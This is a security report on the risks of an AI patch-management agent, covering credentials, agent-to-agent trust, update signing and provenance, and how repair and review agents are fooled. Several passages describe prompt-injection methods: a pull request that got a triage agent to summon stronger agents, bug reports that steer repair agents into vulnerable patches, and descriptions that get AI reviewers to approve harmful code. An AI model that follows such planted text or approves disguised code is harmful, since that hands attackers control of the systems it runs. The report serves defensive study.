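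The frameworks' makers can fairly reply that they leave authorisation to the developer, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in the usual sense, but a default matters because some developers will never change it. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reaches a conclusion similar to Mellafe Zuvic's about LangGraph and two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells authorisation controls, but anyone can check their conclusion in the published code.

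### Credentials that last too long or serve too many

Many credentials work for whoever presents them, so an attacker who gets a hijacked agent to reveal its key no longer needs the agent. Even if staff discover the injection, delete the agent's memory and restart it, the attacker will still have access until the key expires or someone cancels it. If the key has no expiry date, that access could last a long time.

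If five agents share a key, the management server's records show one name for all of them, so staff can't tell which agent leaked it. Cancelling the key also stops the other four agents, so staff may hesitate to do it during an incident.

Similar problems arise when an agent uses a person's account. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026), Michael Scott, security chief of the data company Immuta, says the first thing he wants to know about an agent is whether it has its own identity or uses someone else's. If it uses a person's credentials, its reach depends on whose they are. One agent may also work for several employees with different permissions.

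Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports on the security company Arrakis's 12-week examination of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. Of these agents, 19% had keys or tokens that never expired written into their configuration. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days but still had their access. Some of these run only once a quarter, so they aren't all abandoned, although 44% had not run in 180 days. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending a request that the agent could not verify.

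Arrakis stands to gain from alarming figures, and its customers are not a random sample of companies. But an old trial version of a patch-management agent would be an attractive target if it still held a management-server key, since nobody would be monitoring it.

### Agents that can change their own rights

Limits on an agent do little good if the agent can remove them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend forbidding agents from changing their own privileges. This rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because permission to control other accounts can give an agent the same power.

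A flaw in Microsoft Entra ID, a directory of accounts for people and programs, shows how a hijacked agent could gain an administrator's access. A program's account in Entra is called a service principal. Microsoft added special accounts for AI agents and a role, Agent ID Administrator, for managing them. Microsoft's documentation described the role as covering only agent-related accounts.

The role reached much further in practice, according to *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, a report by the identity-security company Silverfort. Anyone with the role could become the owner of an unrelated service principal, add a new credential to it and sign in as that program. In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user with only this role took over a service principal that had the Global Administrator role, which gives control of the whole directory. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra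 Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) also warned that an attacker could take over an organisation's entire Entra environment this way.

Silverfort thinks this happened because Microsoft had built agent accounts as a kind of service principal, so permission to change the owners of agent accounts also applied to other service principals. Entra's interface didn't mark the role as privileged, which made it easier to assign carelessly.

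About 99% of the organisations Silverfort looked at had at least one privileged service principal to take over, but few had assigned the new role to anyone, which limited the immediate danger. Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April.

Silverfort tested the role with a user account, but an agent given the role, perhaps so that it could create sub-agents, would have had the same power. A patch-management agent may not need a role in the directory. If the organisation runs its own directory servers and they are among the 10,000 endpoints, the agent can have software installed on them with the highest rights, and that software can change anyone's permissions, including the agent's.

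### One agent trusting another's message

Organisations increasingly divide work among several agents, so one might sort tickets while another orders installations. The ticket agent has few rights, but it can ask the installation agent to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it a confused-deputy failure when the stronger agent accepts the weaker one's request as a legitimate instruction. Language models are prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

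Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found a case in the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, a toolkit for building agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that one agent there sorted pull requests (code changes that anyone can propose) and could label and comment on them. The other agents had more authority and started work only when a trusted person, such as a maintainer or collaborator, called them in a comment.

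The sorting agent posted its comments through an ordinary user account with collaborator status. An attacker could therefore write a pull request that got the sorting agent to post a comment calling the stronger agents. The access check would let the comment through because a collaborator had posted it. Lisichkin confirmed this in a copy of the set-up. The model ignored his first attempts, then complied when he presented the call as a routine step under the project's guidelines.

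With the stronger agent's access token, an attacker couldn't change the code directly but could edit other people's comments and submit reviews. Lisichkin showed how these permissions could make a malicious change look as if a person had requested a review and the review agent had approved the code.

Google accepted the report and tightened the repository's security, but paid no reward. It replied that a maintainer still had to merge the malicious change, because the repository didn't merge changes automatically after a bot's review. This is a strong point because the maintainer could refuse, but they would have been looking at forged evidence, and nobody tested how many maintainers would have noticed. In the example organisation, the basic version of the agent doesn't need a person's approval at the final step.

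Days later, Google added new agents with a similar weakness to the same repository. One read messages from the public, and another wrote fixes at a collaborator's request. The first could make that request because it used the same collaborator account. Lisichkin also found ways around the filter that limited which commands the second agent could run. Together, these flaws let anyone who posted an issue run commands on that agent's machine and read a long-lived token and a Google Cloud key stored there.

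Outsiders couldn't tell whether that token allowed changes to the main code. Google said code from the repository had to pass a further internal import and review step before entering the company's codebase, and that the cloud key belonged to a project used only for managing GitHub. Google had removed the affected workflows by 2 July 2026 and confirmed the fix on 21 July.

An agent can also pass on too much authority when it creates a sub-agent. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controlled a sub-agent, in an invented system with 8,100 possible actions. When the main agent had handed over its whole credential, the attacker could perform all 8,100. When the credential covered only the sub-agent's task, the attacker could perform 1.5 on average. This result follows almost directly from the simulation's setup, but it illustrates that an attacker's reach grows with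 the system unless the credential is limited to the task.

### What a hijacker gains in the example organisation

The table covers rights the example agent has from the start and others an organisation might add later for convenience. The row on backups draws on *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), which points out that restoring systems may fail if the same identity can alter backups or recovery settings.

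| Excess right | What a hijacker gains |
|---|---|
| One key for all 10,000 endpoints, when the current task covers 200 | Code on every endpoint instead of on 200 |
| Installing any package from any repository | The attacker's own software on the endpoints, where a fixed list would allow only packages that staff had chosen |
| Sending scripts through the management server | Administrator commands on endpoints without the need for a package |
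| Pausing or reversing any update | Known flaws that stay open or return, with no malicious file for a scanner to find |
| Deleting or editing logs | Less evidence of what the agent did and who prompted it |
| A key that never expires | Access that continues after staff have cleaned or switched off the agent |
| A ticket account with the status of IT staff | Requests that other agents accept as coming from an administrator |
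| Changing accounts, or installing software on directory servers | New accounts and rights that still work after staff cancel the agent's key |
| Changing backups or recovery settings | Endpoints that staff can't restore, or that come back with the attacker's changes |

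## What do signatures and provenance records prove about an update?

If a hijacked agent orders a malicious update, the installer on each endpoint can still reject the file, mainly when its digital signature is missing or invalid.

To sign a file, the publisher's software computes a hash, a short string that changes if even one byte of the file changes. It uses a private key, which only the publisher should have, to turn that hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the file. A valid signature therefore proves that somebody used this key to sign this exact file, whichever server it came from. A draft guide from ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, advises publishers to treat the servers that distribute their updates as untrusted. If publishers do this, installers should reject any files that an attacker alters after taking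 over a download server.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the signing key signed those exact bytes. That person could be a thief who stole the key, and the code could be harmful, because signing doesn't check what the code does. The file could also be out of date. If version 4 of a PDF reader fixes a flaw in version 3, the signature on version 3 remains valid, and an attacker can offer the old file to a laptop as a genuine update. A signature that covers only the file also doesn't show which machines the update is for.

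Publishers can fix the last two problems by also signing a description of the update. In ENISA's worked example, the maker of a thermostat signs a manifest that contains the update's hash and size, the product model, the versions it can replace, an expiry time and a counter that only goes up. The thermostat can then reject a genuine update that is old or meant for another model. The manifest can't show that the code is harmless, though, because a publisher that doesn't know about an intruder in its build system will sign the malicious version too.

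### SolarWinds: a valid signature on malicious code

Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds, a Texas company, released versions of its Orion network-monitoring software that contained a backdoor, and signed them as usual. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders never changed the company's source code repository. They planted a program in the automated build system, and it inserted the backdoor while Orion was being built. They had tested the method in October 2019. Tenable's *Solorigate* notes that the backdoored file carried a valid certificate, so operating systems trusted it.

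Customers who checked the signature would have found it valid, and an engineer who reviewed the source code would have found nothing wrong. The security company FireEye alerted SolarWinds on 12 December 2020, according to company filings in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020). The first infected release had come out about nine months earlier.

Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers received a compromised update, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), which attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds estimates that the intruders then hacked fewer than 100 of these customers. The victims included nine US federal agencies, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds,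 Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*.

For patch management, the larger number is the better guide to how far a signed malicious update can spread. SolarWinds reasonably objects that news reports have confused the two numbers. The larger one counts downloads, but some customers never installed the file, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact its operators. That contact mattered because these intruders wanted to spy on a small number of targets. Code written to destroy data wouldn't have needed to contact anyone, and could have run on every server that installed the update.

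### How The Update Framework checks an update

Signatures also failed less dramatically long before SolarWinds. *A Look In the Mirror*, by Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, examined ten popular package managers, the programs that download and install software. All ten had security mechanisms, but an attacker could exploit weaknesses in each by intercepting the connection or running a malicious mirror (a copy of a repository). Work by Cappos and Samuel led to The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for securing any update system.

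TUF divides the authority to approve updates among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own small metadata file, which describes the updates but doesn't contain them. Each role can require signatures from several keys before its file counts as valid.

- The root role signs the list of keys that the other roles may use.
- The targets role signs the list of artefacts, with the hash and size of each. It can delegate part of this list, for example by letting one team sign only for its own packages.
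- The snapshot role signs a list of the current version numbers of all the targets files.
- The timestamp role signs a short statement that identifies the latest snapshot.

Suppose an installer wants to know whether the PDF reader has an update. It goes through five steps:

1. It starts from a trusted copy of the root file, which came with the installer, and looks for newer ones. It has to accept them one at a time, without skipping a version. Each needs enough signatures from the old keys and enough from the new ones, so a stranger can't introduce new keys.
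2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date and the version number. If the version is the same as last time, nothing has changed and the installer stops.
3. It downloads the snapshot and compares it with the details in the timestamp file. The version number of each targets file must be at least as high as before, and no targets file may have disappeared from the list.
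4. It downloads the targets file and checks its signature, its expiry date and that its version matches the snapshot.
5. It downloads the PDF reader's update, up to the size in the targets file, and compares the hash. Only then does TUF hand the file over for installation.

If any of these checks fails, the installer stops the update and reports the problem.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What stops it |
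|---|---|---|
| Forged file | Replaces the update with another file | The targets role, whose signed hash won't match |
| Rollback | Offers older metadata so that the machine installs an older version | Mainly the snapshot role, because version numbers can't go down; the timestamp file protects the snapshot's own version |
| Freeze | Keeps serving the same old files, so the machine never learns of a fix | The timestamp role, because its file expires soon |
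| Mix of versions | Combines genuine files that were never current together | The snapshot role, which lists the files that belong together |

Expiry dates catch a freeze because the attacker can replay an old timestamp file but can't extend its date. If the file is valid for one day, an installer that checks every hour will detect the freeze within about a day. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the repository needs a fresh timestamp file so often that an automated process normally signs it. The signing key is therefore kept online, which makes it the easiest key to steal.

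TUF is designed so that theft of the timestamp key does little damage. A thief with only that key can prolong a freeze until the snapshot expires, but can't approve a new file. TUF recommends keeping the other three roles' keys offline, for instance on a separate machine or in special hardware. If an attacker gets enough of the root keys, TUF recommends assuming that the attacker has installed malware on the machines, because safe recovery is then close to impossible.

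Anyone who controls the connection can block an update, and TUF only ensures that the installer detects this. The surrounding software handles the resulting error, so a patch-management agent with the authority to resolve failed checks could bypass TUF's protection by fetching the file some other way.

The protection also depends on the code that performs the checks. In 2022, go-tuf, a version of TUF written in the Go language, turned out to check for rollbacks incorrectly, which could have let an attacker make clients install older software. AKAOMA's *theupdateframework CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* lists the flaw with a severity of 4.3 out of 10.

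TUF's rollback check stops an outsider from passing off old metadata as new, but it doesn't block old versions that the repository still lists. Many repositories deliberately keep old versions available, and the current targets file lists them with valid hashes. TUF leaves the choice among listed files to the application, which matters more when an agent makes that choice. In the experiments with poisoned logs, the agents recommended a downgrade to a vulnerable version, and TUF would allow this if the repository still listed that version. ENISA recommends a separate check on the device that refuses older versions unless a controlled process allows them. This check would stop the downgrade, provided the agent can't grant the exception.

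### Uptane's second repository

Kuppusamy, Lauzon and colleagues (2016) adapted these ideas for cars, where the right update depends on the car's model and on which of its many small computers will run it. They found that existing systems for updating cars relied on ordinary signatures and were designed without considering that an attacker might take over the repository.

Their design, Uptane, whose standard is now at version 2.1.0, uses two repositories. The Image repository lists the software that the manufacturer and its suppliers have released, and its important keys can stay offline. The Director repository selects which of those releases a particular car should install. Its keys are online because it has to respond to each car's current condition. A computer that performs full verification installs an update only if both repositories have approved it. An attacker who controls only the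 Director can therefore withhold an update or send a car genuine software that it shouldn't install, but can't introduce a forged file.

Some car computers are too weak to check everything. According to Uptane's *Best Practices*, those that perform partial verification need only the targets metadata from the Director. The second repository therefore does not directly protect them, and they must rely on a stronger computer in the same car to do the full check.

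Like the Director, a patch-management agent works online and chooses which machine gets which update. The example organisation has no equivalent of the Image repository. If the installers also required each artefact to be on a list signed with keys the agent couldn't use, a hijacked agent could still choose badly from the list but couldn't add to it.

### Why two keys are safer than one, and when they aren't

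Threshold signing makes an update valid only if a set number of separate keys have signed it. Suppose any two of three keys are enough, and an attacker has a 5% chance of getting each one. If the three chances are independent, the attacker gets exactly two keys with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.71%, and all three with probability 0.05³, or 0.01%. The total is about 0.7%, roughly a seventh of the 5% risk with a single key.

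Now suppose that the agent can use some of the keys, and that an attacker has a separate 5% chance of hijacking it.

| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker can sign an update |
|---|---|
| One key, which the agent can't use | 5% |
| Two of three keys, none of which the agent can use | 0.7% |
| Two of three keys, one of which the agent can use | 1.2% |
| Two of three keys, two of which the agent can use | 5.7% |

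If the agent has access to two keys, it can meet the threshold alone, so an attacker only has to hijack the agent to get a malicious update signed. This arrangement is slightly worse than having a single key that the agent can't access, and it gets much worse if the agent is easier to hijack. With 100 attempts, the chance of hijacking even a fairly resistant agent can reach 63%, and the chance of a signed malicious update is then also about 63%.

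A program that can use two signing accounts can meet a two-signature threshold alone. This is easy to overlook because the installer still receives two valid signatures from different keys. TUF requires that each key count only once towards the threshold, but it can't verify that the keys belong to different people.

The keys can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. Two administrators may keep their keys on laptops that the agent manages, so a single malicious update could expose both. Or each may sign whatever the agent's summary describes as a routine browser update, so an attacker who misleads the agent can get both signatures without stealing a key. A threshold wouldn't have prevented the SolarWinds attack either. Three honest employees with well-guarded keys would probably have signed the infected build, since they had no reason to suspect it.

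### What build provenance adds

Build provenance is a verifiable record of how an artefact was made, including the source code it came from and the system that built it. A signature shows which key approved the finished file, while provenance lets the recipient check the steps before that approval.

The most widely discussed standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), currently at version 1.2. SLSA's *Build* sets out these levels of assurance, with level 0 meaning none:

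- At level 1, a record of the build exists. It helps people find mistakes, but an attacker could forge it.
- At level 2, a hosted build platform creates and signs the record. This exposes tampering after the build.
- At level 3, the build platform is also hardened against attack, to prevent tampering during the build.

SLSA's example of tampering after a build is the attack on Codecov. Customers downloaded a file directly from the company's cloud storage, and an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious replacement. Provenance would have shown that the new file didn't come from the expected source code and build process, but only to customers who compared the record with the values they expected.

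SolarWinds is the harder case because the infected file did come from the right company's build system, and that system was using the right source repository. A level 2 record could have correctly listed both and carried a valid signature. SLSA claims only that its higher levels would have made it more difficult for the attacker to forge the record and remain in the system. A planned addition to the standard, the Build Environment track, is meant to detect tampering with the build system's core components.

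SolarWinds now uses a different remedy, building its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and comparing the results. If an intruder tampered with the build in one environment, the resulting file wouldn't match the other two. This is similar to threshold signing, except that each environment repeats the build instead of approving someone else's result.

Version 1.2 of SLSA also added a Source track, which covers how code gets into the repository. It can show, for example, whether an organisation enforced its own rules for accepting changes. SLSA doesn't assess whether the code is well written or whether the publisher is honest. It rates each artefact separately from the components inside it, so a level 3 program can contain a library with no provenance.

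in-toto, an open framework, covers the whole chain of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, such as review, build and packaging, and who may carry out each one. Whoever completes a step signs a record with the hashes of what went in and what came out. A verifier can then check that nobody skipped a step and that each step started with the files the previous one produced. This would expose a file that someone swapped between the build and the packaging. It would probably have missed the SolarWinds backdoor, which entered within a single step.

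An organisation can't yet expect every update to come with signed provenance records. In its 2026 draft, ENISA recommends that publishers track how source code becomes an artefact, but mentions signed provenance from SLSA or in-toto only for "higher-assurance implementations". A patch-management agent that rejected every update without signed provenance would therefore probably reject many legitimate ones, including urgent security fixes.

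### Public logs and short-lived credentials

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, tries to reduce the risk from stolen keys. A developer or build system proves its identity through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that names that account and expires within minutes. It also records the signing in a transparency log, a public list that anyone can add to. Each new entry affects a hash calculated over the whole list, so outside monitors can detect whether entries are later altered or deleted.

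Such a log can expose a signature that the publisher never authorised. If someone takes over a developer's account and signs a malicious package, the developer can see the entry in the log. But nothing in the log marks the entry as malicious, so the log helps only if somebody monitors it. If an update spreads quickly, machines may install it before the publisher notices the entry.

Trusted publishing applies a similar idea to uploads. Package registries used to rely on tokens that developers stored for months or years, and an attacker who found one could publish new versions. With trusted publishing, which the Python registry PyPI and the JavaScript registry npm offer, a project names a particular automated workflow that may publish its packages. The registry gives that workflow a credential that lasts only minutes, so there is no long-lived upload token to steal. The registry can also record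 which workflow published a package, which makes an upload from anywhere else easy to notice. An attacker who can change the workflow, or the code it builds, can still publish under the project's name, and the record will look correct.

### What an agent can send without a publisher's signature

All these methods protect artefacts that come from a publisher, but most management servers can also send scripts and settings that no publisher made. ENISA counts configuration and policy changes as updates because they can change how a machine behaves, but organisations often handle them differently from software. The installer typically checks that the instruction came from the management server, but there may be no publisher's signature to check. If the agent can order these changes, an attacker can avoid TUF, thresholds and provenance by sending a script instead of a package.

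The limits of signatures and provenance records are clearest when the agent writes its own script for a flaw that has no patch yet. The script is new, so it has no known hash to compare against, no earlier version and no outside publisher. An organisation could require a signature on every script, but if the agent signs its own scripts automatically, the signature proves only that they came from the agent, which the management server can already verify from the agent's credential.

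An agent may also have a legitimate reason to sign software. IT departments often repackage a publisher's installer to add licence details or company settings. This changes the bytes and breaks the publisher's signature, so they sign the new package with an internal key that all their endpoints trust. If the example organisation gives this job to its agent, it will probably let the agent call a signing service. Such a service usually keeps the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without revealing the key. This prevents theft of the key, but a hijacked agent could still use the service to sign a malicious package.

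The Update Framework (TUF) forbids online keys, meaning keys in automated use, for any role that clients ultimately trust for files they may install. A key that an agent can use with nobody present is an online key, even if it is stored in a hardware security module. An organisation that follows the rule can let its agent prepare a package, but people have to sign it with keys the agent can't access. This delays urgent fixes, and the organisation bought the agent mainly to avoid such delays.

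If the organisation lets the agent sign packages, its signing and provenance records will be little help in finding a malicious one. The package will have a valid signature from a key the endpoints trust. The provenance record may correctly show that the organisation's own build system made the package from its own repository, after a change by the agent's account. The signature will also appear in a transparency log, but anyone checking the log for unauthorised signatures will see the same account that signs legitimate packages every day.

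## Can a harmful patch pass the agent's tests and review?

A patch with a valid signature can still contain harmful code, so the agent has to check the content some other way, usually by testing and reviewing the patch. What it can check depends on who wrote the patch.

If an intruder adds harmful code to a publisher's release, the agent often receives that release without its source code. It can install the release on a test machine, confirm that programs still start, and read the release notes, which the attacker may have written. Harmful code that does nothing for its first month would pass these checks.

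An agent that writes the fix itself can read the code and often run existing tests. But an attacker then only has to get a misleading description of a problem to the agent, instead of breaking into a publisher. The agent in the example organisation would face this risk if it drafted a script for a flaw that has no patch, or repaired the company's own software. The best evidence comes from program-repair agents, which read a bug report and edit the source code to fix the bug.

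### Bug reports that lead to vulnerable fixes

In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) rewrote bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of 300 real bugs. Each rewritten report still described the real bug but added false technical details suggesting that the fix needed extra code, which was vulnerable. The attacker in this study could submit reports and see the resulting patches, but couldn't change the project's code, its tests or the model.

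The researchers tested 12 combinations of three agents (SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and ExpeRepair) and five Claude and Gemini models. Of the patches that fixed the bug and passed every test, 71% to 91% contained the vulnerability. Three other attacks they adapted for comparison never exceeded 20%.

The 91% figure covers only about 30 patches, because it came from a weak model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed just 11% of the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 in the same agent fixed 48%, and 78% of those fixes were vulnerable, so about 37% of all its attempts produced a working but vulnerable patch. An attacker can't always exploit such a vulnerability. Chen and colleagues triggered it in 10% to 73% of the correct patches, depending on the combination, but they tried only a limited set of inputs, so the true figures could be higher.

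In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models and added a stronger attack. They wrote 750 misleading reports, covering five kinds of vulnerability for each of 150 bugs, and gave them to mini-SWE-agent. The last column of the table is calculated from their results for comparison with the 71% to 91% in the earlier study.

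| Model | 2025 attack: working but vulnerable patches, share of attempts | New attack: working but vulnerable patches, share of attempts | New attack: share of working patches that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 18.8% | 52.5% | 83% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 23.2% | 54.0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R | 26.4% | 48.5% | 76% |

The old attack did much worse on the newer models, but this doesn't show that those models are safer. The old attack's reports were tailored to particular agents, and Trad and colleagues had to reconstruct them for four of the five kinds of vulnerability. They also kept a new report only after it had worked on a trial agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, which a real attacker could do too.

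The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 206 reports that had fooled all three models, and it produced working but vulnerable patches for 85.4% of them. They suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely. The test can't show this because it excluded every report that any of the three models had resisted. Even if Opus 4.5 had resisted all the excluded reports, the attack would still have succeeded on about 23% of all 750 reports.

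A smaller experiment is closer to patch management because some of its bug reports asked the agent to undo an earlier security fix. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) wrote 51 reports for five well-known Python projects and gave them to SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 46 cases. Of the 14 reports that complained about an earlier fix, 13 led the agent to reopen the old vulnerability. Writing a report cost about $0.0003 on average, and having the agent process it cost $0.87.

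### Why passing the tests is weak evidence

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with what a developer expected, so it covers only behaviour that someone thought to check. Testing catches accidental mistakes fairly well. If a mistake affects 1% of inputs, 500 tests on randomly chosen inputs have a 99% chance of hitting it.

An attacker can choose a flaw that the tests are unlikely to trigger. Suppose the harmful code runs only when the program receives one particular 8-byte value. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such values, so running a million random tests a second for a year would have roughly a one in 600,000 chance of finding it. Chen and colleagues similarly made their vulnerable code run only on inputs that ordinary tests don't contain. They recommend testing a wider range of inputs or restricting the new paths that a patch may add to a program. For example, a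 project could hold back any patch with new code that no test runs.

When Przymus and colleagues ran the projects' full test suites on their 51 patches, 35 caused no new failures, 12 failed outright, and 4 caused a few extra failures that were within the project's tolerance. Patches that undid a security fix failed most often (7 of 14), possibly because developers often add a test when they fix a vulnerability. None of the 10 patches that attacked the testing environment failed.

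Tests can also miss security flaws when nobody is attacking. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) uses a benchmark of 186 programming tasks with separate tests for function and security. The coding agent OpenCode, running GPT-5.4, passed the functional tests on 93% of the tasks but the security tests on only 28%. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) found that repair agents added vulnerabilities in response to ordinary bug reports. The vulnerabilities were of the same general types as the developers' own mistakes but in different places in the code, so the agents weren't simply copying those mistakes.

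### What other automatic checks add

Four other methods cover some of what ordinary tests leave out.

| Method | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Differential testing, which runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results | Unintended changes, without anyone having to specify the right answer | Changes that appear only on untried inputs; someone also has to decide which differences the fix was meant to cause |
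| Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs | Crashes and memory errors that no developer thought of | Flaws with a very rare trigger, and flaws that cause no visible error, such as a missing permission check |
| Static analysis, which examines code without running it | Code that no test reaches | Flaws that don't match one of its rules |
| Formal verification, which proves mathematically that code has a stated property | Every input that the proof covers | Properties that nobody stated, and any code outside the proof |

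Differential testing and fuzzing also work on a publisher's finished release, though a legitimate new version may differ from the old one in hundreds of ways. Formal verification normally needs the source code and a precise statement of what the software should do, and few organisations have both for the software they buy.

Static analysis is inexpensive and common, but it performed poorly in these studies. GitHub's CodeQL flagged none of the 51 patches in the experiment by Przymus and colleagues. Trad and colleagues used their new attack to collect patches that worked but were vulnerable. Semgrep flagged 32% to 40% of these, and Bandit flagged 10% to 13%. Semgrep did better on flaws that involve an obviously dangerous operation, such as running a system command, than on flaws that depend on context. Results also depend on the attack. Chen and colleagues used Bandit to identify the vulnerable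 patches in their study, so a project that ran Bandit might have caught many of them.

### AI models as reviewers

A second AI model can review the patch before anyone installs it, but its detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) showed six models 247 real files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. Given a neutral prompt, five of the models flagged more than 95% of the vulnerable files, but they also flagged between 88% and 97% of the fixed ones. Some of the fixed files may have had other, real defects. The models also often gave the wrong reason for flagging a vulnerable file. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six, did so 46% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 71% of the time.

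The text that accompanies the code can also change a model's verdict. When the prompt included a claim that a file was free of the flaw being checked for, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97% to 4%, while Opus 4.5's fell only from 96% to 89%.

Alexopoulos and colleagues then tested two review systems, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on isolated copies of 20 real projects. They submitted 33 changes, each reintroducing a known vulnerability, with descriptions that presented the changes as safe. Stock phrases didn't work and sometimes had the opposite effect. Descriptions refined against a private copy of the reviewer got 32 of the 33 changes approved. When the researchers removed the descriptions, the review systems caught the vulnerability in every affected case.

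This suggests hiding the description from the reviewer, but Trad and colleagues found that their reviewers did better when they could see the original bug report. The published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught a little under half of the harmful patches when it saw only the patch and the static-analysis results, and about 70% when it also saw the report. The two findings are compatible because a bug report lets the reviewer notice code that isn't needed to fix the bug, whereas a description of the patch can mislead the reviewer into thinking dangerous code is safe. An organisation could run one review with the accompanying text and one without, and hold the patch if either review flagged it, although neither study tested this.

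The reviewers in that study often recognised what the code did but accepted an innocent explanation for it. In a sample of 600 missed attacks, they mistook the harmful code for part of an ordinary fix or feature in 359 cases. In another 161, they looked for an open statement of malicious intent, which an attacker has no reason to provide.

There is little direct evidence on whether a model tends to overlook its own mistakes. DeepSeek-R was the only model that Trad and colleagues used both to write patches and to review them. With the bug report available, it classified 65.6% of its own patches correctly, compared with 62.5% of GPT-5-Mini's and 64.9% of MiniMax-M2.5's, so it showed no sign of favouring its own work. Different models can also share weaknesses. If the three models that wrote patches had failed independently, all three would have failed on about 103 of the 750 reports, but they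 did so on 206. Part of this overlap probably arose because some bugs are easy for every model to fix.

The reviewer's task may matter more than which model it uses. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* describes FALCON, a tool that has a model attack the changed code and then checks whether the attack worked. If it did, the coding agent receives the evidence and tries again, for up to five rounds. This improved the security results in every reported configuration, even though the same model wrote the code, attacked it and checked the outcome. A model may approve its own code too readily when asked for an opinion, but a working attack is hard to dismiss. The method can still miss a flaw if the model doesn't generate an attack that exposes it.

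Files in the repository can also steer a reviewer. Some AI reviewers load an instruction file from the project they are reviewing, so a change that edits this file can alter the rules for its own review. Attackers have already tried this on an open-source project. A reviewer can avoid the problem by taking instructions only from the last approved version, but it still has to read the new code, and the attack in the AI Now Institute's brief used text hidden in code. An attacker may also spread the harm over several changes that each look reasonable. According to *PRWeaver* (2026), AI reviewers typically examine one change at a time, and researchers have hardly tested whether these reviewers can detect an attack spread across several.

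A reviewer's warning also has to reach someone who acts on it. In the experiment by Przymus and colleagues, GitHub Copilot gave some hint of a security problem on 30 of the 51 patches, but only one hint was in the high-confidence comments that it shows directly. Many of the others were in low-confidence comments, which a person has to open.

### Where automated repair works well

Repair agents can be very good at fixing real vulnerabilities when the request is honest. In *BountyBench* (2025), OpenAI's Codex CLI with o4-mini, a model now well over a year old, produced 39 patches that stopped a known attack. Of these, 36 (92%) also passed every check that the software still worked properly.

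Agents also do well when a strong automatic check identifies exactly what is wrong. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) combines formal verification with randomised testing of two compilers that coding agents had written. Repair agents fixed every defect the testing detected.

However, a patch can stop a known attack without being a complete repair. *CodeMechanic* (2026) includes a manual audit of patches that had passed this kind of test. Of the 23 patches by the agent PatchAgent that the auditors didn't class as incorrect, only five did exactly the same thing as the developers' fix. Some audited patches blocked the reported fault but left related problems that the developers had fixed.

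These successes are consistent with the attack studies, because the agents were working from real vulnerabilities rather than an attacker's account of one. Even a highly skilled agent can add a vulnerability when an attacker requests it in a plausible report. The example organisation could therefore get much of the benefit by letting its agent write fixes only for flaws that staff or a trusted scanner have confirmed. The agent would also have to work from the confirmed finding rather than the original ticket, which could still contain an attacker's suggested repair.

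## Which real incidents come closest to this scenario?

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding agent, which was downloaded thousands of times in the roughly eight hours it was available. The attacker had probably stolen the publishing token by hijacking another AI agent, which sorted the project's bug reports. Unlike the agents in this scenario, that agent didn't manage patches, and it had no permission to publish software.

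Other attackers have taken over a publisher's account or a management server without hijacking any AI. Those incidents are better evidence of how far and how quickly an attacker can move after gaining control of part of the update channel.

### From a bug report to Cline's publishing tokens

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an automated job to their GitHub repository in which Anthropic's model Claude read and responded to each new issue, or bug report. According to Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline's own account of the incident, any GitHub user could start this job by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while handling it. Anyone who could mislead Claude could therefore run code on the machine that ran the job.

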